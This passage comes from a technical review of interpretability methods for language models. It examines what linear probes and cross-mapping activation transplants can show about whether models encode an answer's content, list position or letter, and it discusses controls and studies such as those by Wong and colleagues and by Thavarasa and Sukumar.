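| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The linear probe and the network predict parts of speech equally well, but the network's success is much weaker evidence about ELMo because it could also have learned nearly any other labelling of the words. When Hewitt and Liang cut the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on random tags fell to 80.6%, while its accuracy on parts of speech hardly changed. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

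These controls measure what the probe can memorise, so they don't directly address an XOR that is already in the vector. A researcher could adapt them by putting a name that is irrelevant to the answer, "Alice:" or "Bob:", before each question and training a second probe to read the XOR of the name and the printed letter. If the second probe is as accurate as the probe for the chosen colour, the colour probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model represents the colour for its own use.

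### Readable information that the model does not use

Later layers may not use a property that a probe can read, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out. Some properties are also readable before a model is trained. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) studied a transformer on a task with a known formula, ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B, which gives one digit of the number N in base B. After training, linear probes could read the intermediate quantity ⌊N/B^D⌋ with an R² of 0.96. But the intermediate quantities were already substantially readable in places before training, so a good probe score for them is consistent with the model working through the formula step by step but does not show that it does.

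Interventions give more direct evidence. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) swapped parts of the internal state between recordings with different emotions. Probes could read the emotion from a part of the state outside the directions that feed the answer, but swapping this part barely changed the answers, with no effect above 0.0206. Swapping the part aligned with the answer had an effect of up to 0.4983 in one model and dataset. In that same case, swapping the outside part in the middle layers moved the option scores towards the emotion of the recording it came from, but rarely far enough to change the answer. Whether the model counts as using such information therefore depends partly on whether one measures scores or answers.

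A probe's weights are also a poor guide to which features affect the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) examined a probe for truth using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features. Changing features chosen with the help of their activation statistics flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, about three times as often as changing the features closest to the probe's direction. This small study covers a single probe, but it shows that even an accurate probe can pick out the wrong features.

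### Decoding the winner before the answer

Wong and colleagues provide the most relevant case for multiple choice, because they trained probes, tested them with shuffled letters and then intervened on what the probes read. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers), with 2,365 four-option science questions from ARC-Easy and 100 colour questions like the one about the green object.

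In the colour questions, the right option repeats a word from the question, so a probe for correctness could succeed by detecting the repetition. The researchers therefore trained their probes on 90% of the science questions and tested them on the rest, keeping each question's four options together. The correctness probe at the line break after each option was weak in early layers and improved with depth. Without retraining, it identified the right option in every colour question in layers 12–27 of Llama and 20–35 of Qwen.

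Wong and colleagues fitted another probe, with four classes, to predict which option would win. At the line break after the last option, the winner became readable in the middle layers. At the tokens of the answer prefix, "Answer: (", accuracy stayed low until the later layers and then rose sharply.

During training the letters were always in their usual order, so the class "A" also meant "first row". The test with shuffled letters therefore scored the same probe, without retraining, against both the letter and the row.

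| Where the probe reads | Winner's new letter | Winner's row |
|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option, middle layers | accuracy collapses | accuracy stays high |
| Answer prefix, late layers | accuracy nears its ceiling | accuracy collapses |

This is good evidence that the code a probe can read changes between the two places. Wong and colleagues call the row target the "content position" and conclude that the model first selects a winner "in content space". But shuffling only the letters leaves each answer in the same row, so it cannot show whether the model selects a row or the content in it.

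The probe most likely reads a pointer to an option's place in the list, because its four classes stand for places and the contents change from question to question. The second option might be "evaporation" in one question and "a magnet" in another. If a vector encoded only "evaporation", a fixed linear probe could not tell that this option came second in a question it had never seen. The same vector may also encode the content, but a probe with these classes can't show that. Showing it would require classes such as "green" and "red", which recur across many prompts and appear in every place in the list.

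### Replacing what the probes read

To test whether the model uses the code for the winner, Wong and colleagues transplanted only the directions that the four-way probe reads. Their prompts came in pairs in which the right option had exchanged either its letter or its text with another option. They measured *faithfulness*:

faithfulness = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_R) / (ℓ_D − ℓ_R)

Here ℓ is the model's score for the donor's answer letter in the patched run, the ordinary recipient run (R) and the donor run (D). A value of 0 means that the transplant did not change this score, and 1 means that it raised the score to its level in the donor run.

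The effect was negligible at the line break after the last option, even though the winner had been readable there. It was also negligible at the word "Answer", then rose sharply to above 1 at the opening bracket, the last token before the answer.

When only the letters differ, the winning option is in the same row in both prompts, so transplanting a pointer to that row would change little even if the model relied on it. The pairs with exchanged texts are a better test because the winning option's row differs between the two prompts. Transplanting had a negligible effect in these pairs too.

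This is evidence that the model does not depend on those particular directions at that position. The model may still have selected its answer early. Later layers could read that answer from the ends of the individual options or from other directions at the same line break. Wong and colleagues also warn that a failed intervention may have changed too few dimensions.

A separate set of transplants used the vectors at the line break after each option, where the correctness probe had worked. Each transplant matched options either by content (the vector after "white" went to the position after "white") or by symbol (the vector after option A went to the position after option A). The table gives the faithfulness for the probe's single direction, with the result for the whole vector in brackets.

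| Model and change | Matched by content | Matched by symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, letters exchanged | −0.01 (1.02) | 0.87 (0.94) |
| Llama, texts exchanged | −0.28 (0.70) | 0.75 (0.18) |
| Qwen, letters exchanged | 0.05 (0.76) | 0.45 (0.72) |
| Qwen, texts exchanged | 0.00 (0.71) | 0.38 (0.91) |

The single direction has a clear effect only when the transplant matches options by symbol. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign of a component tied to the symbol, but a correctness score with no information about letters would produce much the same pattern. Suppose white is the right answer, the donor's list includes "A. white" and "B. grey", and the recipient's includes "A. grey" and "B. white". Matching by content copies white's high score onto white's already high score, so almost nothing changes. Matching by symbol copies white's high score onto grey and grey's low score onto white. Grey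 now looks like the right answer, and its letter in the recipient is A, the same letter that the donor run would print. The same reasoning applies when the letters are exchanged and the texts stay in place.

The whole-vector results need similar care. When a transplant matches options by content, donor and recipient contain the same content at that position, so content cannot be what changes the answer. Yet the faithfulness of these transplants ranges from 0.70 to 1.02. When the letters were exchanged, the row is also the same, so the letter is the most likely cause. Wong and colleagues argue that the whole vector is rich in content, because matching by content worked better than matching by symbol when the texts were exchanged. This was true in Llama (0.70 against 0.18), but not in Qwen (0.71 against 0.91).

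### A near-perfect probe that fails on new words

Probes can also fail to generalise when the words change, and such failures are easy to misread. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, asked whether language models represent who did what to whom. Their sentences describe pairs of people, such as a doctor and a nurse or a driver and a passenger, either of whom may be the one who acts. A linear probe on the full vector at the last token of the sentence in Qwen3.6-27B identified who acted with an accuracy of 0.989 when its training data included the same pair. On a pair it had not seen in training, its accuracy was 0.283, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. For J-space, a small component of the vector that researchers can translate into words, accuracy fell from 0.587 to 0.320.

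An accuracy far below chance means that the probe is picking up something with the signs reversed. Because this happened for every part of the vector they tested, Dawlah and colleagues attribute the reversal to the probing setup. The result therefore does not show that the model has no general representation of roles.

Part of the problem may be the labels, which record whether a designated person, such as the doctor, is the one who acts. A probe at the last token can learn to tell "the doctor acted" from "the nurse acted", which works perfectly for that pair. But when the sentence is about a driver and a passenger, nothing in it indicates which of them the experimenters designated.

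At the token that names the person, the label has the same meaning for every pair, and a probe on the full vector did transfer to new pairs, with accuracies from 0.594 to 0.644 across three models. The vector therefore seems to contain some general information about roles, although the probe recovers it far less accurately than the within-pair score suggests. In Qwen, a probe on a random low-dimensional part of the vector transferred better (0.713) than one on the full vector (0.594), perhaps because a probe on the full vector can fit more details specific to the training pairs.

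### What a probe result can establish

If a probe fails under a new answer mapping, its direction is not mapping-invariant. The failure is weaker evidence about the model, as the formula with s, m and ε shows. Suppose green had the letter A throughout training, so m was always +1. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the best linear probe points along u + εx, the difference between the average vectors for the two choices. When red has the letter A, m is −1, and the vector's projection onto this direction is s(1 − ε²).

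- If ε is below 1, the probe follows the letter.
- If ε is above 1, it follows the colour.
- If ε is exactly 1, it can only guess.

The outcome depends on whether the letter or the colour has the stronger signal in the vector x, not on which of them later layers use. Whether the letter is stronger, the colour is stronger, or the two are equal, x carries the colour under both mappings, and a probe trained on both mappings could find it. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* uses the case of equal strengths to argue that probes could fail whenever a feature that was constant in training changes.

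A failed probe may also be too insensitive to detect what is there. Han and colleagues checked this by adding a known answer signal to the vectors where their probe had failed to find the final answer. The probe detected the signal at a tenth of its full strength. This makes it less likely that the probe was insensitive in general, though the model might encode the answer in a direction they did not test. Interventions would still be worth trying even if the vectors held no readable information, since some steering vectors change answers along directions where probes find nothing.

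A probe's success is more informative when the test rules out simpler explanations. Each content the probe predicts should appear in every row and under every letter across the dataset, and the researcher should test the probe on mappings that were not in its training data. The test should also include cases where the model's choice differs from the content named in the question. For example, if the prompt calls an object green and the model wrongly picks red, a probe for the model's choice should output "red", while a probe that has only picked up the question will output "green".

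A probe that passes these tests gives a researcher a layer, a position and a direction to try in a transplant, but other directions may predict the property equally well. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) sorted the errors of medical language models into three types and compared probe weights with vectors built from differences between classes. The two had quite different geometry but almost the same accuracy, 51.2% and 51.5%. When two directions are equally accurate, only separate transplants can show whether the model uses one of them, both or neither.

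## How a cross-mapping transplant is designed and read

A transplant tests how the later layers use a vector, but only if competing accounts of what the vector represents predict different answers. Most of the design work is therefore choosing the two prompts.

### Choosing the donor and the recipient

Suppose both prompts describe a box and ask for its colour. The donor's box is green and the recipient's is red.

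| Row | Donor | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B. yellow | A. red |
| 2 | C. green | B. blue |
| 3 | D. red | C. yellow |
| 4 | A. blue | D. green |
| The model's own answer | C | A |

In the donor run, the model chooses green, which is in row 2 and has the letter C. The experimenter copies the last token's vector from this run into the recipient run and checks which letter the model prints there.

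- D means content-following, because green has the letter D in the recipient's list.
- C means symbol-following, because the donor run was about to print C.
- B means row-following, because B labels the recipient's second row.
- A means that the transplant had no effect, because the recipient would have chosen red anyway.

Random shuffling seldom produces such a pair. Keep the recipient above fixed. In the donor's list, green can stand in any of four rows with any of four letters, which makes 16 combinations. D already stands for content-following and A for no effect, so green's letter in the donor must be B or C. Its row must then be the one that the recipient labels with the other of these two letters. Only two combinations qualify: row 2 with the letter C, and row 3 with the letter B. With n options and the same n letters in both prompts, the share of combinations that separates all four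 outcomes is

(n − 2)(n − 3) / n²

If an experimenter shuffles the options at random, every outcome has a different letter in 12.5% of pairs with four options, 56% with ten, and none with two or three. Scoring every four-option pair therefore means including mostly pairs in which at least two outcomes share a letter. Mueller and colleagues warn that naive sampling of donors can underrepresent or exclude crucial settings.

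It helps to use both qualifying combinations because a disturbed model might drift towards one letter, such as B. This would look like row-following when the donor has green in row 2 under C, but like symbol-following when the donor has green in row 3 under B. A real row pointer would make the recipient print B after the row-2 donor and C after the row-3 donor.

Another way to separate the outcomes is to label the donor's options with letters that do not occur in the recipient's list, such as W to Z. A symbol code then predicts a letter that no other account predicts, and three options are enough. However, the model may be less likely to output a letter that is missing from the recipient's list. If so, the experiment will underestimate symbol-following in the middle layers, where later heads can still copy a letter from that list.

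The wording of the question can also affect the result. If the vector holds only the request "find the colour of the box", the recipient will find red and print A, as it would without the transplant, so the request cannot be mistaken for the content of an answer. But the donor's text also contains the word "green". The vector might hold green as the colour to look for, before the model has settled on an option, and the recipient would still print D. To check this, the experimenter can remove green from the donor's list of options and leave the donor's question unchanged. If the recipient still prints D, the vector carried the colour from the question, since the donor had no green option to choose.

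### Running the transplant and sorting the answers

The experimenter saves the last token's vector after every layer of the donor run and records the recipient's own answer. The experimenter then reruns the recipient once for each layer, inserting the donor's vector from that same layer, and records the highest-scoring letter.

The replacement leaves the vectors at the recipient's earlier positions unchanged, so attention in the later layers can still use information from the recipient's list. The later layers could use that list to convert a code for green into the letter D. Their only information about the donor's list is whatever the copied vector contains.

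The last token is convenient because every prompt has exactly one. When transplanting at the ends of the options, the experimenter must also decide which donor option to pair with which recipient option. Wong and colleagues got very different results from matching the options by content and matching them by symbol.

The share of each outcome can then be plotted against the layer. If a model's last token holds the content first, then the row, and finally the letter, transplants for the pair above would give mostly A at early layers, then D, then B, then C. If the model instead selects an option elsewhere and sends only a pointer to the last token, the answers would change from A to B to C. In both cases, a transplant after the last layer must give C.

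Some layers may give mixed results, such as D for half the prompts and B for the other half. The vector may then hold the content for some prompts and a pointer for others, or it may hold both for every prompt, with small differences affecting which one determines the answer. The scores of all the letters help distinguish these cases. If the vector always holds both, the scores of D and B should both rise in nearly every run, whichever letter scores highest.

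With four options, every letter counts as evidence for some outcome, so a transplant that only made the model guess would give each outcome about 25%. Adding a fifth option that none of the hypotheses predicts shows how often the model outputs a letter for an unrelated reason.

### Why two options need more than one transplant

Many studies of preferences offer only two options. Suppose the recipient's list is "A. red, B. green" and the model would choose red without a transplant. If two accounts predict different answers, one of them must predict A, which is also the answer the model would give if the transplant had no effect.

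The table shows this for the four ways of arranging a donor list from which the model chooses green.

| Donor's list | Content | Symbol | Row | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. red, B. green | B | B | B | A |
| A. green, B. red | B | A | A | A |
| B. red, A. green | B | A | B | A |
| B. green, A. red | B | B | A | A |

Distinguishing the accounts requires two donor option lines, such as "B. red, A. green" and then "B. green, A. red". If the recipient answers B after both donors, the vector carries content. Answering A after the first and B after the second indicates that it carries a symbol, while B after the first and A after the second indicates a row. Answering A after both means the transplant had no effect. This test assumes that the vector carries the same kind of information in both donor runs, which is reasonable when they differ only in the arrangement of the options.

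If a transplant damaged the model so that it printed B every time, the result would also look like content-following. The set of donors should therefore include one for which a content code predicts no change, such as a prompt with the list "B. red, A. green" and a question whose answer is red. The content and row accounts both predict that the model will still answer A, and only the symbol account predicts B.

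### Crossing a rule with a truth value

In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar use two-answer donors with rules instead of lettered options. A typical prompt contains the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", eight worked examples and a new number. The model must check whether the condition is true, then output the word the rule assigns to that result.

In the recipient prompt, the number is above 5 and the answer is "dog". Each donor prompt changes the number, the rule or both. Under the swapped rule, the answer is "cat" if the condition is true and "dog" if it is false. The last two columns show what the model should print after the transplant, first if the copied vector carries the truth value and then if it carries the answer word.

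| Change in the donor | Donor's condition | Donor's answer | If truth value | If answer word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New number | false | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule | true | cat | dog | cat |
| Both | false | dog | cat | dog |

The most informative donor differs from the recipient in both its condition and its answer rule. Without a transplant, donor and recipient would each print "dog". If the transplanted vector carries "false", the recipient should print "cat", because its own rule assigns "cat" to a false condition. Copying the donor's answer would produce "dog" instead, as would a transplant that had no effect.

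Results from the three donors can also show whether the vector carries only the rule. If it does, the recipient's condition would stay true, so the new-number donor would leave the answer at "dog" and the two donors with a swapped rule would change it to "cat". No other account in the table predicts this pattern.

Thavarasa and Sukumar measure the result in two ways. A *flip* means that the transplant moves the model's preference from one answer word to the other. It counts only if the two words together still have at least 30% of the probability. If a transplant left "cat" with 2%, "dog" with 1% and everything else with unrelated words, "cat" would be ahead, but the experimenters would not count a flip. The second measure, *recovery*, captures changes too small to flip the answer:

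R = (LD_patched − LD_recipient) / (LD_donor − LD_recipient)

LD is the score of "dog" minus the score of "cat". Suppose it is +4 in the ordinary recipient run and −4 in the donor run. If the transplant lowers it to +1, recovery (R) is 0.375 and the answer remains "dog". If it lowers it to −2, R is 0.75 and the answer flips to "cat". LD cancels any change that the two scores share, whereas Wong and colleagues' faithfulness measure follows a single letter, whose score can rise along with all the others. For the donor with both changes, the flip is a better measure than R, because donor and recipient both favour "dog" and the denominator of R may be close to zero.

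The experiment covered 18 combinations of three models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B) and six prompt languages. The experimenters translated the rules and examples but kept the numerals and the English answer words. They required at least 85% accuracy on the ordinary prompts and dropped every item for which the model got any of the four prompts wrong.

They also fixed the criteria for success before running the 18 combinations. For each combination, they used the layer where the new-number donor flipped the most answers. At that layer, the donor with both changes had to flip at least 60% of answers, and the swapped-rule donor could flip no more than 20%. Otherwise, an experimenter could pick whichever of the 34 to 48 layers best fit the hypothesis.

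### A switch between two layers

In Gemma-3-4B with English prompts, the vector followed the truth value in layers 20 to 22, where the donor with both changes flipped 97–100% of answers and the swapped-rule donor flipped none. At layer 23, the swapped-rule donor flipped 99% and the donor with both changes flipped none, as the answer-word account predicts.

When the whole vector is transplanted at layer 23 or later, the recipient gives the donor's word, but this does not show whether the word is already present at layer 23. The vector there could instead carry the donor's truth value and rule, and later layers could apply the rule to the truth value to produce the same word.

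Transplants at the position of the number flipped the most answers at layers 14 and 15 (83% and 75%), and their effect fell to zero by layer 20. This suggests that the model evaluates the condition at the number and that attention then moves the result to the last token.

Of the 18 combinations, 17 passed. The exception was Qwen3-8B in Tamil, where the donor with both changes flipped 57% of answers at the chosen layer, just below the required 60%. Choosing the layer where the new-number donor flipped the most answers caused this failure. That donor should flip the answer whether the vector carries the truth value or the word, so it cannot be used to find the layer where one replaces the other. In Qwen it flipped at least 95% of answers from layer 23 onwards, so a few items decided which layer ranked highest. At layer 23, where the donor with both changes had its strongest effect, Tamil also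 met the criterion, but Thavarasa and Sukumar still counted the result as a failure. A future study could choose the layer using the donor with both changes, as long as it used separate items for the choice and the test.

The other two models had no such abrupt switch. Qwen's answers followed the truth value most clearly at layer 23, and the swapped-rule donor first flipped 90% of answers at layer 30, in all six languages. In Gemma-3-12B, the truth value was clearest at layer 27, and the answer word replaced it at layer 29 in Chinese, 32 in English, Hindi and Tamil, and 35 in Indonesian and Sinhala.

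In the layers between, the donor with both changes lost much of its effect, while the new-number donor kept flipping the answer. A vector that held some of each code would produce this result. The new-number donor's truth value and answer word both favour "cat", so their effects add up. With both changes, the truth value favours "cat" but the word favours "dog", so their effects compete.

The pattern also held for answers other than "dog" and "cat". In Gemma-3-4B, the switch came between the same two layers when the experimenters used "block" and "allow" or "flag" and "approve", and when they used two-token answers such as "snow leopard" and "tree frog".

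The evidence for other kinds of condition is weaker. The experimenters tried thresholds of 3 and 7, membership in a set of numbers, and whether a letter is a vowel, and the transplant flipped every answer at the best layer for each. But for these conditions they compared only the new-number donor with an unrelated prompt. That donor flips the answer under both accounts, so the result shows that the vector determines the answer, but not whether it carries the truth value or the answer word. The best layers for the thresholds of 3 and 7 were 27 and 29, well past the layer where the vector for the original rule had switched to carrying the answer word.

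### Three answers instead of two

Thavarasa and Sukumar also tested a rule with three answers in Gemma-3-4B. Numbers 5 and above gave "dog", numbers from 2 to 4 gave "cat", and numbers below 2 gave "cow". The donors rotated all three words among the number ranges instead of swapping two. The model answered 91% of the ordinary prompts correctly.

The recipient had a high number and the answer "dog". One donor had "dog" assigned to the middle range and a middle number, so its answer was also "dog". If the vector carried the range, the recipient should apply its own rule to a middle number and print "cat". In layers 18 to 22, this donor flipped 98% of answers, while a donor that changed only the rule flipped none. The switch again came between layers 22 and 23.

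This experiment kept the logic of the two-answer version, in which, for each donor, one account predicts the same output as no effect. Three answers would allow a more direct test, because a single transplant would distinguish both accounts from each other and from no effect. Suppose a donor assigns "cow" to the middle range and has a middle number. The recipient should print "cat" if the vector carries the range, "cow" if it carries the word, and "dog" if the transplant has no effect.

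### A truth value or a pointer?

These results are good evidence that a vector in the middle layers can keep its effect when the words assigned to the outcomes change. They rule out the possibility that the vector simply encodes the word the model is about to print, which corresponds to the option's symbol in multiple choice. They are weaker evidence on whether the vector encodes something that corresponds to the option's content or to its row.

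A code for "true" and a pointer to "the first answer word in the rule" predict the same result for every donor in the table, because a true condition leads to the first answer word both before and after the swap. That word is "dog" in "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", and "cat" after the swap. A recipient with the rule "output cat, unless the number is greater than 5, in which case output dog" would distinguish the code from the pointer, because a true condition would lead to the second word.

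The vector might also carry the number itself, which the later layers would compare with the threshold. Thavarasa and Sukumar consider this unlikely, partly because the number's own position has lost its influence by layer 20, but they say a transplant between different thresholds would settle the question. For example, the donor could have the number 4 and a threshold of 3, and the recipient a threshold of 5. The number 4 would then make the donor's condition true but the recipient's false.

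These rules also differ considerably from ordinary multiple choice. The prompts are synthetic, and the model outputs an answer word instead of a letter. A truth value has the same two possible states in every prompt, so the model can use one fixed code for "true" throughout. But an option's content can be almost anything, and a model that carried it to the last token would have to match it against a new list each time. Thavarasa and Sukumar tried to isolate the step from truth value to answer word in a learned subspace, which raises the separate issue of transfer to new answer words.

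### Copying an answer or combining it with the recipient's list

The model must combine a content code with the recipient's answer mapping before it can print a letter. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, tested this kind of combination in a 6.9-million-parameter language model they built from separate modules. One module reads who holds each object, and another reads where each person is. The modules can exchange information only through a shared channel, the "workspace" of the title.

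Suppose the question is "Where is the football?" The recipient's records give the football to Jeff, whom they place in the room, and they place Bill in the hospital. The donor's records give the football to Bill and place him in the kitchen. The experimenters take the message that the first module sends in the donor run and insert it into the recipient run. Three answers are then possible:

- "Room" means that the receiving module ignored the message.
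- "Kitchen" means that the message carried the donor's final answer and the receiving module copied it.
- "Hospital" means that the message carried something like "Bill" and the receiving module looked up Bill in the recipient's own records.

In a multiple-choice transplant, "Bill" corresponds to the content green, "kitchen" to green's letter in the donor's list (C), and "hospital" to green's letter in the recipient's list (D).

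He and Wu ran 2,048 such cases on four trained versions of the model. Because a donor run can end in a wrong answer, they checked for copying against the donor's actual output. In 1,994 cases, the transplant changed the answer and the donor's output differed from both the recipient's original output and the combined answer. The recipient copied the donor's output in 12 of these cases and gave the combined answer in 1,969.

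This result depended on the choice of donor. A more usual donor would change only who holds the football. Bill would then be in the hospital in both prompts, so the predicted answer would be "hospital" whether the model copies or combines. An experiment by He and Wu demonstrated this problem with two models that had the same architecture but different training data. One had learned to copy and the other to combine. With the usual kind of donor, both models switched to the donor's answer in all 512 cases. When the donor's answer differed from the combined answer, the copying model gave the donor's answer and the combining model gave the combined answer, each in all 512 cases.

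The test was also correct in all 4,096 cases on small networks whose structure determined in advance which module could do the computing. Researchers can rarely check a method against a known answer in large pretrained models.

He and Wu included cases that the model answered wrongly without any intervention, whereas Thavarasa and Sukumar removed them. In versions of the model with less training, the transplant produced the correct combined answer in only 61–73% of cases. He and Wu also gave the model the combined situation as an ordinary prompt, with the donor's facts about who holds what and the recipient's facts about where people are. The transplanted run matched the model's answer to this prompt, errors included, in 90–96% of cases. Most of the wrong answers were therefore mistakes that the model also made without a transplant, rather than failures of the transplant itself.

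The same check would be easy in multiple choice. In the box example, the experimenter would show the model the recipient's list with the text "The box is green". If the model answers C, a content code should also produce C after the transplant, so counting that answer as symbol-following would be wrong. Such cases would be common in close preference questions.

He and Wu's test of a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, uses a task that is closer to a list of labelled options. The model first answers a question about who owns something by giving a name. It is then given a table that assigns each name a locker code, and has to print the code for the name in its previous answer. The experimenters replaced the vector at that name after layer 4 with the vector for a different name, taken from a donor run. The model printed the code that its own table assigned to the donor's name in 71 of 128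 cases, up from 12 without the transplant. It printed the code from the donor run's table in 11 cases, up from 5.

The experimenters then tested how the new name changed the answer. Attention in layers 20 to 27 determines which rows of the table the last token reads. When they restored the original attention in these layers but kept the new name, 71 of the 72 answers that the transplant had changed returned to the original. Inserting only the changed attention, with the original name in place, reproduced 71 of the 72 changed answers. So the name affected the answer almost entirely by changing which row the model read.

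This shows that a pretrained model can use transplanted content to find the matching label in a new list, but not that models ordinarily answer multiple-choice questions this way. The task required the model to write the name before the table appeared, and the transplant was made at that name in an early layer, where the vector probably still represents the name quite directly. In a multiple-choice prompt, the model reads the list before it answers, so it can store which row holds the answer without storing the answer's content.

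Variengien and Winsor's request transplants are one precedent for transplants that should produce an answer found in neither run. In their question-answering task, that answer received more than 80% of the normalised probability after transplants in the middle layers. The effect also held when the question came before the story in the donor prompt and after it in the recipient prompt, so the transplanted vector carried more than the surface form of the prompt.

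A transplant does not always produce the predicted answer. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) describes a transplant in a multimodal model, which takes both images and text. In one example, the recipient starts from 2 and adds 3 to get 5, while the donor reaches an intermediate value of 12 and a final answer of 11. If the transplant moved the intermediate value, the recipient should add 3 to 12 and print 15. The recipient would print 11 if it copied the donor's final answer, 12 if it copied the intermediate value without adding 3, and 5 if the transplant had no effect.

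Only 13 answers changed across 384 transplants, and the changes did not follow the predicted pattern. The recipient's answer matched the donor's final answer in 24 cases. At least 11 of these must have matched before the transplant, since only 13 answers changed, so the 24 matches don't by themselves show copying.

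## What else could explain a transplant that works or fails

A transplant can make the recipient output the letter a hypothesis predicts even when the hypothesis is wrong. The transplant overwrites part of the recipient's own computation, which may be enough to change the answer, and a whole vector carries much more than the property under study. A transplant can also fail in a model that has the representation being tested for, for example because the experimenter chose the wrong layer. These possibilities need different controls.

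### Disturbing the model

A transplant may only disturb the model, making it favour one letter. The usual control inserts a random vector with the same norm (length) as the real one.

David and Fomin (2026) used this control in *Context Is King*, a study of redefined calendars. Their prompts put the weekdays in a new order, so that Monday might come after Wednesday, and asked which day follows a given day. They replaced the vector at that day's name with the vector for another day. Gemma-31B then answered with the day after the substituted one in all 84 transplants (42 pairs of days in each of two orders). A random vector of the same norm produced that answer 14% of the time, the rate for guessing among seven days. Inserting the real vector one token away from the day's name still changed the answer in roughly the first fifth of the layers, but by 45% of the way through the network, only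 inserting it at the name worked.

A random vector is a fairly weak control because it is unlike the vectors the model produces on real text. The model may respond to it by guessing, whereas a real vector from an unrelated prompt could push it towards a particular answer. Vectors from unrelated prompts are therefore a better control, but the prompt's format matters. If the prompt is a multiple-choice question about 7 + 5 and the model picks "12" in the third row, the vector may still encode that row and its letter. An open question avoids this problem because it has no answer options.

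Two real donors can also serve as controls for each other. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gave Gemma 2-2B two arbitrary tokens, A and B, with no indication of which should come next, then copied in the outputs of 16 attention heads from prompts with ten examples of a pattern. Donors with the pattern ABA made the model continue with A in 56% of cases, up from 1%. Donors with the pattern ABB made it continue with B in 73%, up from 8%. Copying randomly chosen other heads left the ABA figure below 1%. The recipients were the same for both patterns, so a general disturbance cannot explain why the answer depended on the donor.

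David and Fomin made a similar comparison. When both prompts used the ordinary calendar, the same kind of transplant produced the next day in the ordinary order. They conclude that the vector encodes the identity of the day, and that the model then applies whichever order the prompt gives. But the donor and recipient prompts used the same order in each experiment, so the vector could already have encoded the next day. A cross-mapping transplant would separate the two explanations, for example by inserting the vector for Tuesday from a prompt with the ordinary calendar into a prompt with the redefined one. The model should then output the day after Tuesday in the redefined order if the vector encodes only "Tuesday", or "Wednesday" if it already encodes the next day.

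### Carrying more than the claimed content

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether attention heads carry a requested computation, such as addition, from one prompt to another. The study used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each kind of task, Quirke looked for heads whose removal damaged that task more than others, checked what a probe could read from them, and tested whether restoring their original output repaired the damage. Only then came the transplants, with these controls:

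- A *same-prompt* control puts the recipient's own activation back into it. Any effect would indicate a fault in the procedure.
- A *same-computation* control uses a donor that asks for the same operation as the recipient in a different surface form.
- A *same-answer* control uses a donor that asks for a different operation but has the same answer.

A transplant can raise the probability of the donor's answer even when the donor and recipient prompts use the same operation. This happened with one head in Qwen2.5-7B that had looked promising on questions about clock times. Removing a group of five heads that included it lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on these questions and by at most 0.486 on others. Restoring this head's output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. When Quirke moved the head's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction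 prompt, the log-probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.209, which multiplies the probability by about 3.4. It rose more, by 1.338, in the same-computation control, where both prompts used the same operation. Scores for impossible answers also rose.

Quirke concludes that the head carried broad features of the donor prompt. The head is in the model's first layer, where a head's output depends on little more than the prompt's words, so transplanting that output is partly like transplanting the text.

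Eight heads or groups of heads in the main results repaired most of the damage when restored at the prompt's tokens, but none transferred the computation cleanly. When transplanted, five had almost no effect or pushed the wrong way, and three shifted the controls by similar amounts. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 items per task. The main tests also transplanted the outputs of heads, and the whole residual stream could hold a computation that none of these heads carries.

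Quirke's claim is about the operation, so a donor with the same answer but a different operation should not produce the effect. In a test for content codes, that donor should work as well as any other, because the claim is about the answer itself. For example, one donor question could be about the colour of a green box and another about the colour of grass. If the vector carries a content code, either transplant should make the recipient print the letter for green. If only the box donor works, the vector probably carries something specific to the question about the box.

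In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) reports transplants that worked even when the donor seemed wrong. The model had to name the emotion in a short text. The donor texts used emotion words such as "devastated", while the recipient texts only described a situation, such as a table set for two beside an urn. Depending on the model, 75% to 87.5% of transplants succeeded when donor and recipient had the same emotion, and all of them succeeded when the emotions differed. Keeman concludes that the transplanted vector carries emotional salience, a signal that the text is emotionally significant, and that the model still works out which emotion it is from the recipient's text.

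The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest. Keeman had only 8 same-emotion pairs, against 17 with different emotions, so the gap amounts to one or two failed transplants. The paper also describes success in two ways. In the first, the answer moves towards the donor's emotion. Perfect success with different emotions would then be evidence that the vector does carry a particular emotion. Keeman's conclusion depends on the second, in which the model correctly names the recipient's emotion. A transplant with no effect could also succeed by that measure, so the result has to be compared with the model's accuracy without a transplant. Scores for content, row and symbol avoid this ambiguity because the letter expected under each account is fixed in advance.

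### Carrying the donor's question

A vector can also carry the donor's question, which the recipient then answers from its own options. Variengien and Winsor show where this happens in Pythia-2.8b, using questions about short stories. Transplanting the last token's vector before layer 13 left the recipient's answer unchanged. At layers 15 and 16, the model applied the donor's question to the recipient's story, as accurately as it normally answers such questions. After layer 27, it gave the donor's answer.

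They also compared the transplanted runs with ordinary prompts that combined the recipient's story with the donor's question. The late components' attention to the text and effect on the output differed by less than 12% between the two. This makes it unlikely that the transplant produced the right answer through a mechanism the model doesn't use on ordinary prompts.

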